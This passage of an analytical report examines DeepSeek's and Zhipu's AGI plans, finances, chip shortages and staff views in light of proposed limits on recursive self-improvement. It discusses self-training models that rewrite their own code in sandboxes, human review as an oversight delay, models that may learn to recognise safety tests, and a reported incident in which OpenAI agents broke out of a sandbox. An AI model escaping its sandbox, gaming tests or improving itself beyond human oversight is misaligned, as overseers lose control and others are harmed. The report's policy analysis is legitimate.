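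### AGI as the only main line

Liang said DeepSeek is pursuing AGI even though people define it differently. He was more specific than the summit speakers about what is missing. He argued that today's AI already outperforms people when given a clear problem and all the context, but that nobody can supply all the context of a job. In his example, a new employee spends two months getting to know a company and can then act on a request to fetch "Xiao Wang", but you have to tell an AI model who Wang is, what his position is and where to find him. A model that could spend the same two months learning could replace the employee.

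He calls this missing ability continual learning, and he places it on a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it:

1. Language models are the foundation.
2. Chain of thought, or written reasoning, was the step for 2025.
3. Agents are the step for 2026. Liang expects them to reach a limit too, without being able to replace an employee.
4. Continual learning comes next. He said that nobody in the world has found a method that really works.
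5. Self-iteration, Liang's term for recursive self-improvement, follows.
6. Embodied AI, meaning robots that do housework or look after old people, comes last, because the models from the fifth step can do most of the work of developing it.

DeepSeek works only on this "main line". Liang considers video generation a good business that has little to do with the limits of intelligence, so the company does not work on it. He also sees no need at present for world models, which simulate how an environment behaves. He treats image handling as a component that later versions of V4 will have.

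Liang first called self-iteration a singularity, then took the word back because he expects a long and gradual process. He told an investor that AGI has no critical point, but that progress may become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research. He said DeepSeek's models should first be useful to its own developers, who can then build the next version faster, and that this is the quickest way to AGI. For now, the models still work alongside people rather than on their own.

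When asked what AGI should do before robots are available, Liang answered that it should help him produce the next version of the model. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November would therefore interfere with the central part of DeepSeek's plan. A Chinese company that wanted AI mainly to sell office software could give up self-iteration more easily.

A limit on large training runs would affect Liang less at first. He said that looking for a way to do continual learning takes ideas and very few chips. He also said his staff call the search a "lucky dip", because anybody can try and nobody knows who will draw a prize. DeepSeek would still need many chips to test a promising idea on a full-sized model.

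### What restraint means

Liang supposed that AI might one day account for a tenth or a fifth of the economy, and he argued for restraint because he thought no company could keep that much for itself. He reasoned that a company that wants 5 percent of the world's GDP would lose to one content with 1 percent, which would lose to one content with 0.1 percent, until the share became too small to sustain a business. He thought OpenAI had begun by believing it could monopolise the field and would keep facing challengers who asked for less.

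DeepSeek therefore passes up some commercial opportunities. When its chatbot suddenly became popular around the Chinese New Year of 2025, the company did not spend money on keeping the new users or try to build the next super-app. Liang compared such opportunities to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and said he picks up the seeds within reach but will not stop for them. He said the company at one time did not even want to maintain the service, but the users would not leave.

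Liang also counts open weights as a form of restraint, and he expects DeepSeek's strongest models to stay open. He sees no conflict between open weights and making money, because running a large model cheaply is difficult even with the weights. He said he would help rivals such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work if they got stuck.

Liang told the investors that these sacrifices were a strategy, because restraint raises the probability of achieving AGI. A company with fewer projects can concentrate on research, and it makes fewer enemies if it doesn't threaten anyone's business. He did not propose withholding any model for being too capable.

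Liang's restraint on profit also makes business harder for his competitors. He remarked that when his staff celebrated a price cut, competitors were certainly not cheering. The Straits Times reported that the share prices of MiniMax and Zhipu fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. By seeking less profit, DeepSeek may make it harder for other Chinese companies to afford a delay of their own.

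### The ten-month pricing rule

DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to them. According to the transcript, the company sets its prices to recover the cost of the hardware in about ten months, which Liang said corresponds to roughly sixfold profit.

Suppose a server costs 3 million yuan (an invented price). Under the rule, it has to bring in 300,000 yuan a month. That adds up to 18 million yuan over five years, six times what the server cost, or 10.8 million over three years, 3.6 times the cost. Liang mentioned both periods, but his "sixfold" fits only the longer one. It also refers to revenue, so DeepSeek would have five times the server's cost left after paying for it, and would still have to pay for electricity, staff and research out of that.

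This is a large profit for a company that talks about restraint, as one of the investors told Liang during the meeting. Liang agreed that he could cut the price. But he said he was charging less than he could, because doubling the price would lose him few customers and nearly double his revenue. He also did not expect a lower price to increase use much, because everybody could already afford the current one.

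The limit on profit also protects the business. Other companies can download DeepSeek's models and offer the same service, but Liang believed their costs were several times higher. By charging six times its own cost, DeepSeek can undercut them and still earn well. If it charged a hundred times its cost, even a competitor with much higher costs could take its customers, so open weights limit DeepSeek's prices even if Liang wants higher profits.

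Within three months DeepSeek raised its prices steeply. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported the new rates per million output tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates):

| Model | Old price | Peak hours from 16 August | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

If the old prices recovered the cost of the hardware in ten months, and neither costs nor use changed, the new ones would recover it in about two months at peak rates and a little over four at off-peak rates. The ten-month rule would then describe DeepSeek's prices in May, not set a lasting cap. But costs may well have risen, since Liang was willing to pay extra for chips. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably" by moving work to quieter hours, which suggests a shortage of computing power.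 The new prices were still far below the $50 that Anthropic charged for its Fable 5 model.

### Too few chips

Liang attributed almost every difference between DeepSeek and the American leaders to compute. He did not think the Americans had cleverer people. Chinese researchers have less experience because they have fewer chips and so can run fewer experiments.

Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 chips, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H series, and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. Outsiders had guessed much higher. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, published in 2024, cited an analyst's estimate that the company had access to more than 50,000 chips of that generation through its parent, High-Flyer. Liang was asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage, but investors would have a serious complaint if they later discovered a large hidden stock.

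The shortage limits the size of DeepSeek's models. Liang compared models by their activated parameters, the weights a model uses for each piece of text. He believed that the largest American models activate about 800 billion, while Chinese models activate a few tens of billions. American companies do not usually publish such figures, so his figure for their models may be a guess. He said that training a model of that size would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek was not considering it. He hoped to begin training a model with about 150 billion activated parameters, at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

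He summed up the position as one or two years behind, with a twentieth of the American compute. 80,000 Hours estimated a similar compute ratio of sixteen to one. The lag is longer than the four to eight months that outside testers found and the three to six months in DeepSeek's own report on V4, which ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quoted. In the transcript, Liang gives several ranges for the lag within a few sentences, beginning at six months, and later says that Chinese models might replace foreign ones this year. He may have been comparing DeepSeek with unreleased American models in one place and released ones in another, or the software may have transcribed him incorrectly.

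Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and Liang thought the big internet companies were getting perhaps ten times as many. He estimated that four 950s do the work of one Nvidia GB300, which makes the whole allocation equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s, and that the 950s arrive two years later.

Liang saw software as less of a problem. Developers have long preferred Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software used to program its chips. He expected this advantage to disappear because AI can now help write a replacement, new chips are designed for AI alone, and a programming language called TileLang makes it easier to move models between different kinds of chips. He thought DeepSeek could prove within a year that Chinese chips work well. He expected Huawei's limited production to hold Chinese companies back for longer, until about 2028, but probably not for another five years.

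In his most sensitive remark, Liang said the internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" chips. He did not say whose rules these chips break. He might have meant American export controls, but Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products. He added that most of the machines arriving in the next few months would be Nvidia's, and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to help it improve its software.

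The shortage weakens one reason for a slowdown agreement, at least for DeepSeek. A limit set just above today's American models would not constrain a company that cannot train a model at that level. Liang could accept such a limit without giving up much, so his acceptance would be little evidence that he is willing to stop. A limit on buying chips would be far harder for him to accept. He told the investors that he would be very happy if he could turn all their money into chips within six months at a reasonable price.

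### What has changed since 2023

DeepSeek has had AGI as its goal since it was founded. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reports that High-Flyer named DeepSeek in May 2023 and announced that it would work on human-level AI and explore the mysteries of AGI. In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said that the company's destination was AGI, that the company would stay open, and that cloud services were something it did along the way. He repeated all three points in 2026.

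Liang's explanation of the American lead has changed. In 2024 he said that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He thought Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people, and he said that more investment does not produce more innovation. By 2026 he was telling investors that the gap came down to resources, including capital. Both explanations may be true at different times, since a company that has learned to do original research may then find that it cannot afford to test its ideas. But the newer explanation was also more useful for raising money.

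He has also changed his mind about outside investors. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money in the short term, and he said his problem was the ban on advanced chips. Xinmin Weekly (2025) quotes an earlier remark of his that you probably can't find a commercial reason for a company to do open-ended basic research. He compared such research to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and people in the house are eager to play. By 2026 High-Flyer's money was no longer enough for DeepSeek to train larger models and keep its staff. DeepSeek had suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025 and lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others, according to Chinese press reports collected by ChinaTalk. Liang had refused to give one large company a 20 percent stake.

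The terms Liang obtained in the first funding round leave him in charge and, on paper, freer than most founders to accept a slowdown. The investors could not force him to hurry or stop him from delaying a model, apart from whatever the state fund can do with its small vote.

In practice the investors may still have influence. Some had already pressed for more ways to charge users, Mint reported, and DeepSeek was strengthening its teams for agents that could bring in revenue. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Asked how he would balance research and the capital market, Liang said he wanted both. He thought a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses was possible in 2026, and that a billion would probably cover all his costs. If technical progress stopped, he said, he could live by selling access to the existing models. He also told the investors that the government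 "won't give me a single cent", although the state fund invested a few weeks later. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* suggests that the remark may have been meant to reassure investors that he would look after their money.

This fallback matters for a slowdown, because it suggests that DeepSeek could survive a pause in research if its rivals paused too.

### Patience about products, ambition about capability

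One can read the transcript as evidence that a company may pursue AGI without racing. ChinaTalk remarked that Liang does not sound like someone racing against time. DeepSeek's staff have no performance targets, and Fortune (2026) quotes Liang as saying that assigned work should take up no more than half their time. They rarely work overtime, in an industry known for "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Liang said a setback might delay AGI by a year but would not prevent it as long as the team stayed together. He also saw an advantage in being behind, because it leaves more time to find clever methods.

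Liang expected the leading models to end up much alike, differing in cost, timing and user experience. His argument about market shares also implies that nobody can own AGI. A founder who believes this has less reason to panic over a six-month delay than one who thinks the first company to reach AGI will take everything. If Liang is sincere, he should give little weight to the common objection that a slowdown would let the winner dominate everyone else for good.

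But he gave other reasons for the relaxed schedule. He said that research needs free time and that a company with few projects has less to do. He hopes to cut the lag behind the Americans to six months or even three, and he wants his models to speed up their own development. He likes to release a new version every two or three months. All the examples of restraint in the transcript concern users, profits, products or ownership. He accepts smaller models because he lacks chips, and he intends to train larger ones when he gets them. This supports a less hopeful reading, that DeepSeek gives up nearly everything except capability.

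ChinaTalk also pointed out that the dangers of AGI did not come up in the four-hour meeting. The investors asked about chips, data, revenue and how long continual learning would take. ChinaTalk had already noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity but not safety. A founder is unlikely to air his worries at a fundraising meeting, and two of Liang's researchers, Chen Deli and Liu Shengyu, have spoken publicly about such dangers. Still, Liang described machines that develop their own successors and replace employees, and presented this as the easiest route, so he had an obvious opportunity to mention any special precautions he thought this step needed.

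The less hopeful reading fits the transcript better, but it does not mean that Liang refused to slow down. He spoke two months before OpenAI disclosed its accident and the American employees published their statement, and nobody asked him whether he would slow down if others did. His patience would make a joint slowdown easier for him to bear, but it gives him no reason to want one.

Liang said he cannot compromise on keeping his team together. He said many of them stay because they want to work somewhere that can achieve AGI, so a long pause might drive them to a competitor. He also said he can push a decision through only when the company already agrees with it. If that is true, DeepSeek is unlikely to accept a serious limit on its research unless its researchers come to think the danger justifies one.

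## Zhipu: Tang Jie's memo and the money raised in September 2026

On 11 July 2026, seven weeks after Liang spoke to DeepSeek's investors, Tang Jie of Zhipu sent his staff a memo titled "The giant wave has come". Tang shared Liang's goal of AGI but had a more definite plan. He wrote that Zhipu would spend the next two years on AGI research and would not chase quick income from applications. Part of the plan is a model that trains itself and rewrites its own code. In September the company raised about $5 billion and told the stock exchange that some of it would pay for this.

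Tang's words are better documented than Liang's. 36Kr's *Zhipu founder Tang Jie issues an internal letter* (2026) printed the memo on the day he sent it, and reporters at Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post saw copies. Tang addressed it to everyone at Zhipu and to "partners" who care about the future of AI, and he sent it two days before the company completed a $4 billion sale of new shares, so he probably expected investors to read it.

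### The "Touch High" plan

Tang named the plan "Touch High", in Chinese *mogao*, a word for jumping to reach as high as you can. He presented it as a break from the rest of the industry, which was hurrying to make money. The Standard translated his most quoted line as "Anything short of the summit is failure".

Tang defined AGI as AI that captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence", according to *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). The South Korean news site OhmyNews adds that he meant more than the intelligence of a single genius, and that such a system could create fundamental knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This standard is far higher than matching people at most intellectual work, and closer to what others call superintelligence.

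Tang offered no definition of AGI in his letter to staff on 8 January, the day Zhipu's shares began trading. He wrote that nobody, including Zhipu, could say exactly what AGI is or how to get there (Chen, 2026, *On Zhipu's listing day, Tang Jie issues an internal letter*). His July definition is bolder but hard to apply, because nobody knows how to add up human intelligence and compare a machine with the total.

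The Chinese text suggests that Zhipu is committing to two years of investment without setting a date for reaching AGI. Ke (2026), in *The giant wave has come*, quotes Tang as aiming for "the next high ground" of AGI during that time. OhmyNews instead reads the two years as a countdown to AGI.

Zhipu does not intend to stop selling, either. According to 36Kr, the platform through which customers use its models was earning at a rate of 1.7 billion yuan a year (about $255 million) in March, 60 times as much as a year before. Tang objects to letting sales determine the research. In his January letter, he admitted that short-term gains and excitement had sometimes distracted Zhipu in 2023 and 2024, and that it had lost its way. He credited DeepSeek with waking the company up. Liang had talked to him about AGI in 2023, but Tang had not realised at the time how determined Liang was.

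The memo sets out four lines of work:

1. Long-horizon tasks. A model should carry a project from beginning to end, learning and remembering as it works. Given an aim such as designing a new cancer drug, it would break the job into thousands of smaller tasks by itself.
2. Autonomous agent systems. Many specialised agents should work together, review each other's code and share out resources, so that AI becomes a "digital employee". OhmyNews reports that Tang used to talk about companies of one person and now expects companies of none.
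3. Fully self-training models, which produce their own training data and eventually change their own code.
4. Security governance, meaning constraints that become firmer as the models become more capable.

Tang is more optimistic than Liang, believing that memory, continual learning and a model's ability to judge its own work are all close to solved. Liang thought that nobody yet had a working method for continual learning. The two men may mean different things by the term. According to OhmyNews, Tang argues that developers now release new versions within months or even weeks, and that this already comes close to continual learning. But a model that its developers replace every few weeks still does not learn a customer's business on the job, as the new employee in Liang's example does.

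### Self-training and the speed limit

Tang says developers have used up most of the high-quality text people have written, so he wants to turn computing power into what he calls the fuel of evolution. Ke describes three steps toward this, each leaving people with less to do.

Zhipu would first build a "factory" for synthetic data, in which models write the material that later models learn from. It would then use self-play, in which AI systems compete against each other and learn from the results, as programs did to master Go. Self-play works best where a computer can check the result, as it can in programming by running the code. There is no such check for a legal argument or a business plan. Finally, the system would gain the ability to rebuild its own code inside a secure "sandbox", an environment closed off from the outside. Tang wants the system's evolution to be free of the physical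 limits of human engineers.

The last aim conflicts with what Americans later proposed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Human engineers already limit the speed because they need time to read results, argue about them and decide what to try next. During that time, somebody may notice that a model is doing something strange. Amodei wants to preserve something like this delay, which Tang describes as an obstacle to remove.

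Amodei's limit applies only to *full* recursive self-improvement, so Zhipu could probably keep the data factory and much of the self-play, and continue with long tasks and agents. It would have to give up, or at least slow down, the final step, in which the system changes its own code faster than people can follow. However, Tang presents that step as the purpose of the whole sequence.

Tang wrote his memo ten days before OpenAI disclosed its accident and 17 days before the American employees published their statement, so he was not rejecting anybody's proposal. The accident still raises a doubt about his plan, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, and a sandbox is the only precaution for self-training that Ke's account mentions.

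According to OhmyNews, Tang also believes that leading American companies are already building clusters of one or two million chips, mainly so that models can train themselves. If he is right, a Chinese company that gave up self-training while the Americans continued would quickly fall behind. A joint limit would give him less reason to hurry, but only if he could check that the Americans were keeping to it.

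Zhipu is also poorly placed to win such a race, because self-training replaces scarce human data and labour with compute, and Zhipu has much less compute than its American rivals. Even if it were purely self-interested, Zhipu might therefore welcome a speed limit, provided it reliably held the Americans to a human pace too. Nothing in the memo suggests that Tang has considered this.

Tang makes one argument that limiting individual models would not address. According to OhmyNews, he cites a calculation from *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, in which no single model ever exceeds human level, but the number of copies that can run at once grows tenfold each year and reaches 100 million after five years (which implies about 1,000 at the start). The copies would share the same underlying model and pass on experience freely, so Tang considers the group equivalent to a superintelligence.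 Unless Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds covered groups as well as single models, the main limit on such a group would be the number of chips.

### Putting ethics and law into the model

Tang stressed the fourth line of work most, according to OhmyNews and Yang Liang (2026), in *After share price plunge, Zhipu boss Tang Jie issues an internal letter*. He wants to abandon safety "patches" attached from outside and instead write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's value function as basic axioms. In his view, the AI should work for human welfare and be loyal to the laws of the state.

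A filter is a separate program that checks what users ask or what the model answers, and blocks whatever looks forbidden. If somebody asks how to break into a hospital's computers, the filter stops the reply, but the model would still answer without the filter. Developers can instead build the rule into the model by rewarding it during training for declining such requests, which makes the model itself less likely to answer them. Developers commonly use both methods.

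There is good reason to prefer the second for the systems Tang has in mind. An agent that works on a project for weeks takes thousands of small steps, and most of them look harmless even if the project is not. A model that had learned to care about the result might notice a pattern that a filter checking one message at a time could easily miss.

"Axiom" is too strong a word for what training can produce, though. An axiom in logic holds in every case, whereas training only makes some behaviour more likely, and the model may still act differently in situations its training did not cover. Tang also seems to use "value function" loosely. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current situation, and engineers cannot simply write a law into it.

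Ethics and national law may also conflict, and the accounts of the memo do not explain which would take priority. For a Chinese company, national law includes political restrictions on content. These restrictions would then remain in the model when its weights are used abroad. Malaysia's national AI platform runs on Zhipu's open models, as Tang boasted in January. OhmyNews worries that a country using such a model in its courts or ministries imports another state's rules, though it adds that American models reflect their government's wishes too.

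Tang turns to mechanistic interpretability to find out whether the rules work inside the model. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) describes it as a major direction of Zhipu's safety research. Researchers in this field try to work out which parts of a neural network produce a given decision, and why. A model that passes a safety test may have learned the rule, or may only have learned to recognise tests. A researcher who could read its internal workings might be able to tell which.

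Tang promised resources on the scale of ten billion for this. The Chinese phrase Ke quotes doesn't specify a currency. OhmyNews assumes yuan, which would make it about $1.5 billion, a very large sum for a field of mostly small research teams. But "resources" could include chips and staff that Zhipu would pay for anyway, and the accounts give no timetable.

None of this would clearly delay a model. Tang comes closest to calling for a delay when he says that safety constraints must become firmer as capability grows. Taken strictly, that would oblige Zhipu to hold back a model that had outgrown its safeguards, but in the published accounts he does not draw that conclusion. He names no ability that would make Zhipu stop training and no test that a model must pass before release, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which ask companies to set such thresholds. He plans to work on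 safety and capability at the same time, but does not say what Zhipu would do if capability advanced faster.

His insistence on national law could matter more, because he could hardly object on principle if Beijing limited how fast a model may train its successor. Without such a limit, a model that follows the law could still do so at any speed the law allows. Business Standard, carrying Bloomberg's report on the memo, notes that Tang started Zhipu with state backing and described serving national strategic purposes as its founding principle.

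### Security through openness

Tang argued in the same memo that genuine security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. "We choose a different path," he wrote. Zhipu would push towards the limits of intelligence while making the results as widely available as possible. It had released GLM-5.2, its best model at the time, under a licence that lets anyone download it and use it commercially.

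He had particular barriers in mind. Anthropic bans Chinese developers from using its products, and it had recently restricted some of its strongest models temporarily after the American government asked it to suspend access for foreign nationals. From Beijing, a closed frontier model looks like something a foreign government can switch off. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and part of Tang's argument is more about who controls AI than whether AI might cause an accident.

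As an argument about accidents, it resembles the case for open-source software. If anyone can examine a program, more people will find its faults, and the public need not trust one company's word. This applies only partly to AI, because programmers can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly unknown. Still, with an open model, outsiders can run experiments that its owner would not permit or think of. If the interpretability research succeeds, they will be able to understand much more of what is inside the model.

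The main difficulty is that Zhipu cannot recall published weights, whatever it discovers later. It also cannot make users keep the safeguards, since anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out a filter. OhmyNews claims that users cannot strip out rules built into the model itself, but it gives no evidence, and the claim is doubtful. Zhipu would build in the rules by training, which adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. Building the rules in makes them harder to remove and protects against careless users, but it would not stop a determined user from removing them.

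The objection is strongest for a skill that Tang advertises. OhmyNews reports that one of his examples of a long-horizon task is a tireless search for weaknesses in software by a model that has learned how the best security experts think. A company with a closed model like this could give the software's maintainers access first, with a few months to fix the weaknesses. If Zhipu published the weights, attackers would get the model on the same day as everyone else. OhmyNews quotes the memo as promising openness without distinguishing between users, which seems to rule out such a head start.

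A defender of openness can reply that keeping models closed does not prevent accidents either. OpenAI kept its weights private, and its agents still broke into other companies. Staff or spies may also steal weights, and then only the thief gains access. The best open models also trail the closed ones by some months, so by the time Zhipu releases a model with a dangerous ability, American companies have usually had that ability for a while and defenders have had some time to prepare.

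That last point is a fair defence of GLM-5.2, but it gets weaker the closer Zhipu comes to Tang's goal, because a company at the frontier would be publishing models with abilities that nobody has yet had time to prepare for. If Zhipu succeeded, it would have to choose between openness and caution much more often than it does now.

Tang may not get to decide whether Zhipu's models stay open. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang was writing just after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Such limits would bring Tang's principle that frontier AI should stay open to everyone into conflict with his principle that Zhipu should serve the nation's strategy. Zhipu's origins suggest that it would follow the nation's strategy.

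### The September money and the pressure of a listing

On Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei published the first of his two essays, Zhipu announced that it had raised about $5 billion. OhmyNews (2026), in a second commentary, contrasted this with the American call to slow down. It makes a striking contrast, but Zhipu was not answering Amodei. It had launched the sale on Friday, the day before the essay appeared, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). It was also Zhipu's third large fundraising of the year, as Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) and Reuters show:

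| Sale in 2026 | Price per share | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing, January | HK$116.20 | HK$4.3 billion ($0.5 billion) |
| New shares, July | HK$1,588 | HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) |
| New shares, September | HK$714 | HK$15.7 billion ($2 billion) |
| Convertible bonds, September | HK$892.50 if converted | HK$23.6 billion ($3 billion) |

am730's *Zhipu places shares and issues convertible bonds* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Zhipu plans to spend the September money. About 60 percent, or $3 billion, will go to the next generation of GLM models, the "Fully Self Training" system, and the computing power to train and run them. The company set aside 15 percent for expansion, investments and possible takeovers, and the remaining 25 percent for its finances and daily operations. It expects to spend all of the money by 30 June 2028, close to the end of Tang's two years.

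So Zhipu put the most contested part of the memo into its formal plans after the American employees had published their warning about automated AI research. The memo's safety part is harder to find in those plans. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) lists automated training data, long-range reasoning and adapting models to Chinese chips among the uses of the money, but neither account mentions interpretability. Zhipu could fund it from its general research budget or the July money. But if the promised ten billion means yuan, it would equal half of the $3 billion, and an item that large would probably be listed separately.

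The filing also qualifies the vow to go without quick income. According to am730, the 15 percent is meant to speed up the commercial use of Zhipu's *tongyong rengong zhineng* models. Tang uses the same term for AGI, so within two months the company had applied it both to the sum of human intelligence and to products that customers can already buy.

By the end of August, Zhipu had spent all the money from its January listing and about 35 percent of what it raised in July, am730 reported. That is about $1.4 billion in seven weeks, more than five times its platform's annualized revenue in March. Some of it may have been advance payment for chips. Zhipu depends on investors to keep funding it, and its share price affects how much it can raise.

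Zhipu's share price rose about fourteenfold from the listing to mid-July, then fell by half before the September sale. Tang wrote his memo just after a lock-up that barred some early investors from selling had ended, and accounts differ on how the price was moving at the time. Yang Liang reported a fall of more than 19 percent, while 36Kr thought the price had held steady. On the following Monday, Zhipu's shares closed almost flat while those of its rival MiniMax lost 17 percent. Talk of AGI does not explain the difference, because MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had just promised to take no salary until his company achieves it. In September, Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 10.5 percent on the day after it announced the share sale, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026).

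Most of Tang's investors can sell their shares on any trading day, while Liang's have almost no votes and cannot sell for five years. Tang's investors can therefore punish a delay by selling, without having to outvote him. Zhipu could hardly keep a long delay secret, since a listed company has to disclose decisions that affect its share price. This duty would also be of some use in a joint slowdown, because rivals and governments can learn from Zhipu's filings what it is raising money for. Nobody can learn this from DeepSeek in the same way.

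The bonds give Zhipu a deadline for raising its share price. They pay no interest, and buyers paid slightly more than face value because they can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50. If the shares are worth more than that, the buyers will make the exchange and Zhipu will owe them nothing; otherwise, it must repay about $3 billion in September 2027. The shares stood at HK$793 just before the sale, so they had to rise by about an eighth within a year to reach the exchange price. Yicai's *Zhipu completes placement of new H shares and issue of zero-coupon convertible bonds* (2026) confirmed that both sales had closed by 18 September. If Zhipu held back a major model in the summer of 2027, it would do so just when it most needed good news for its shareholders.

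## Two DeepSeek researchers on AI's dangers: Chen Deli and Liu Shengyu

Employees, as well as founders and shareholders, affect whether a Chinese company slows down. Liang Wenfeng told investors that he can push a decision through at DeepSeek only when the company already agrees with it, so his staff's beliefs matter. Two of his researchers have publicly discussed the dangers of AI. In November 2025, Chen Deli warned that AI could take over most human work. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu wrote that a few companies might keep the most advanced AI for themselves. Neither called for a slowdown in the remarks that journalists quoted, and Liu gave reasons for carrying on.

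### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

Chen, a senior researcher, spoke on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises in the eastern town of Wuzhen. His talk was DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). He shared the stage with the chief executives of five other young companies, whose products include robots and video games.

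Chen said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but expected its effect on society to be negative, according to Business Today's *DeepSeek returns after year-long silence, researcher warns of AI's threat* (2025). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* reports his prediction that AI would be a great help to people in the near term, could start to replace some of their work within five to ten years, and could take over most of it within ten to twenty. Society would then face "a massive challenge", he said, and technology companies would have to act as "defenders".

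The reports give little detail about what a defender would do. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* mentions one specific duty, that companies should disclose which professions are likely to disappear. IBTimes UK's *Within 10 Years, Many Jobs Could Vanish, Warns DeepSeek Senior Researcher* (2025) describes a larger role, reporting that most jobs could go unless technology companies take moral responsibility for protecting society. But in TMTPost's quotation, the companies step in after AI has taken over most work, so Chen may not have meant that they could prevent it.

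Although disclosure would not delay anything, it could still be useful, because AI companies can see which tasks their customers hand over to models and may notice that a profession is in trouble before its members do. But a warning doesn't pay for anyone's retraining. DeepSeek's low prices also give employers more reason to replace the workers Chen wanted to protect.

Chen was describing AI that works as intended, whereas the American signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about automated AI research. Even a perfectly obedient model could put an accountant out of work. More time for alignment research would not help the accountant much, but slower AI development might, by leaving more time to retrain. Someone with Chen's worries therefore has a different reason to favour slowing down, though the published reports do not show Chen drawing that conclusion.

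### An engineer who expects AI to replace him

Liu's essay appeared on the messaging app WeChat on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its title translates as "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". The essay passed 100,000 views and reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, according to Yang Liang's *DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu sparks debate* (2026). Liu had joined DeepSeek in April 2025 from Peking University, where he had captained the student supercomputing team.

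He writes kernels, the small programs that run one step of a model's calculation on a chip. For DeepSeek's V4.1 he wrote the main kernel for attention, the step in which a model works out how much each earlier word matters. DoNews's *I hope the person who revolutionises me is myself* (2026), a column on the essay, explains that the way an engineer divides up such a calculation and orders its memory use can change its speed several times over.

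Faster kernels matter to a company with few chips. Suppose attention takes up 40 percent of a model's running time (an invented figure). An attention kernel that is twice as fast would cut the total time by 20 percent, so DeepSeek could do 25 percent more work without buying more chips.

Liu wrote that a year earlier AI could only look things up for him, read code and find bugs. By September 2026 it could read the chip's low-level instructions, measure how long each one stalled and improve a kernel by itself. He expected AI to write kernels at least as well as he does within six to twelve months. He also saw that he was speeding this up, because the better his kernels are, the faster DeepSeek can train and run new models, and the sooner one of them will replace him.

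This is a small, first-hand example of AI helping to build better AI, the process behind the American proposals. It also suggests a limit, since even a kernel that took no time would save only the 40 percent that attention uses in the example above. To keep speeding up, AI would have to improve the other parts of the work too, including the choice of which experiments to run.

Chen had predicted that AI would begin to replace some human work in five to ten years. Ten months later, his colleague Liu predicted that his own highly specialised craft would last a year at most. Liu did not expect to lose his job, but he minded losing work he loved. He thought he would have to become a "mech pilot" who directs AI agents, like a master knitter who has to work with a knitting machine.

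### Why Liu carries on

Liu considered holding back, but Park (2026), in *Anthropic's control of AI would be like Hitler getting the atomic bomb first*, quotes him as saying that even if he gave up, or deliberately disrupted the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would keep improving and overtake him. He said he could only join "a cruel arms race" as long as everybody was bent on destroying themselves. If somebody had to make him obsolete, he hoped it would be himself. He also enjoys the work, according to NetEase's *Is the DeepSeek kernel chief's viral essay a counter-attack on Anthropic?* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha.

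At the end of the essay he described two possible futures. In one, AI makes production so plentiful that the world reaches something like communism. The other resembles *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city controlled by giant corporations. There, a tiny minority would use the most advanced AI and everybody else would have very weak versions. It would become ever harder for people to move up in society, because they would need the best AI and could not get it. Sanyan Finance's *DeepSeek's kernel chief* (2026) describes this as a closed loop.

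Liu therefore believes that the most advanced AI should be available to everyone, openly and cheaply. "I don't trust that Anthropic or OpenAI can do it that way," he wrote, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, which drew on a report in the South China Morning Post. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or AGI, and, admitting some exaggeration, compared that to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he had chosen to stay at DeepSeek because it publishes powerful, fast models, which might pull the world back a little from *Cyberpunk 2077*.

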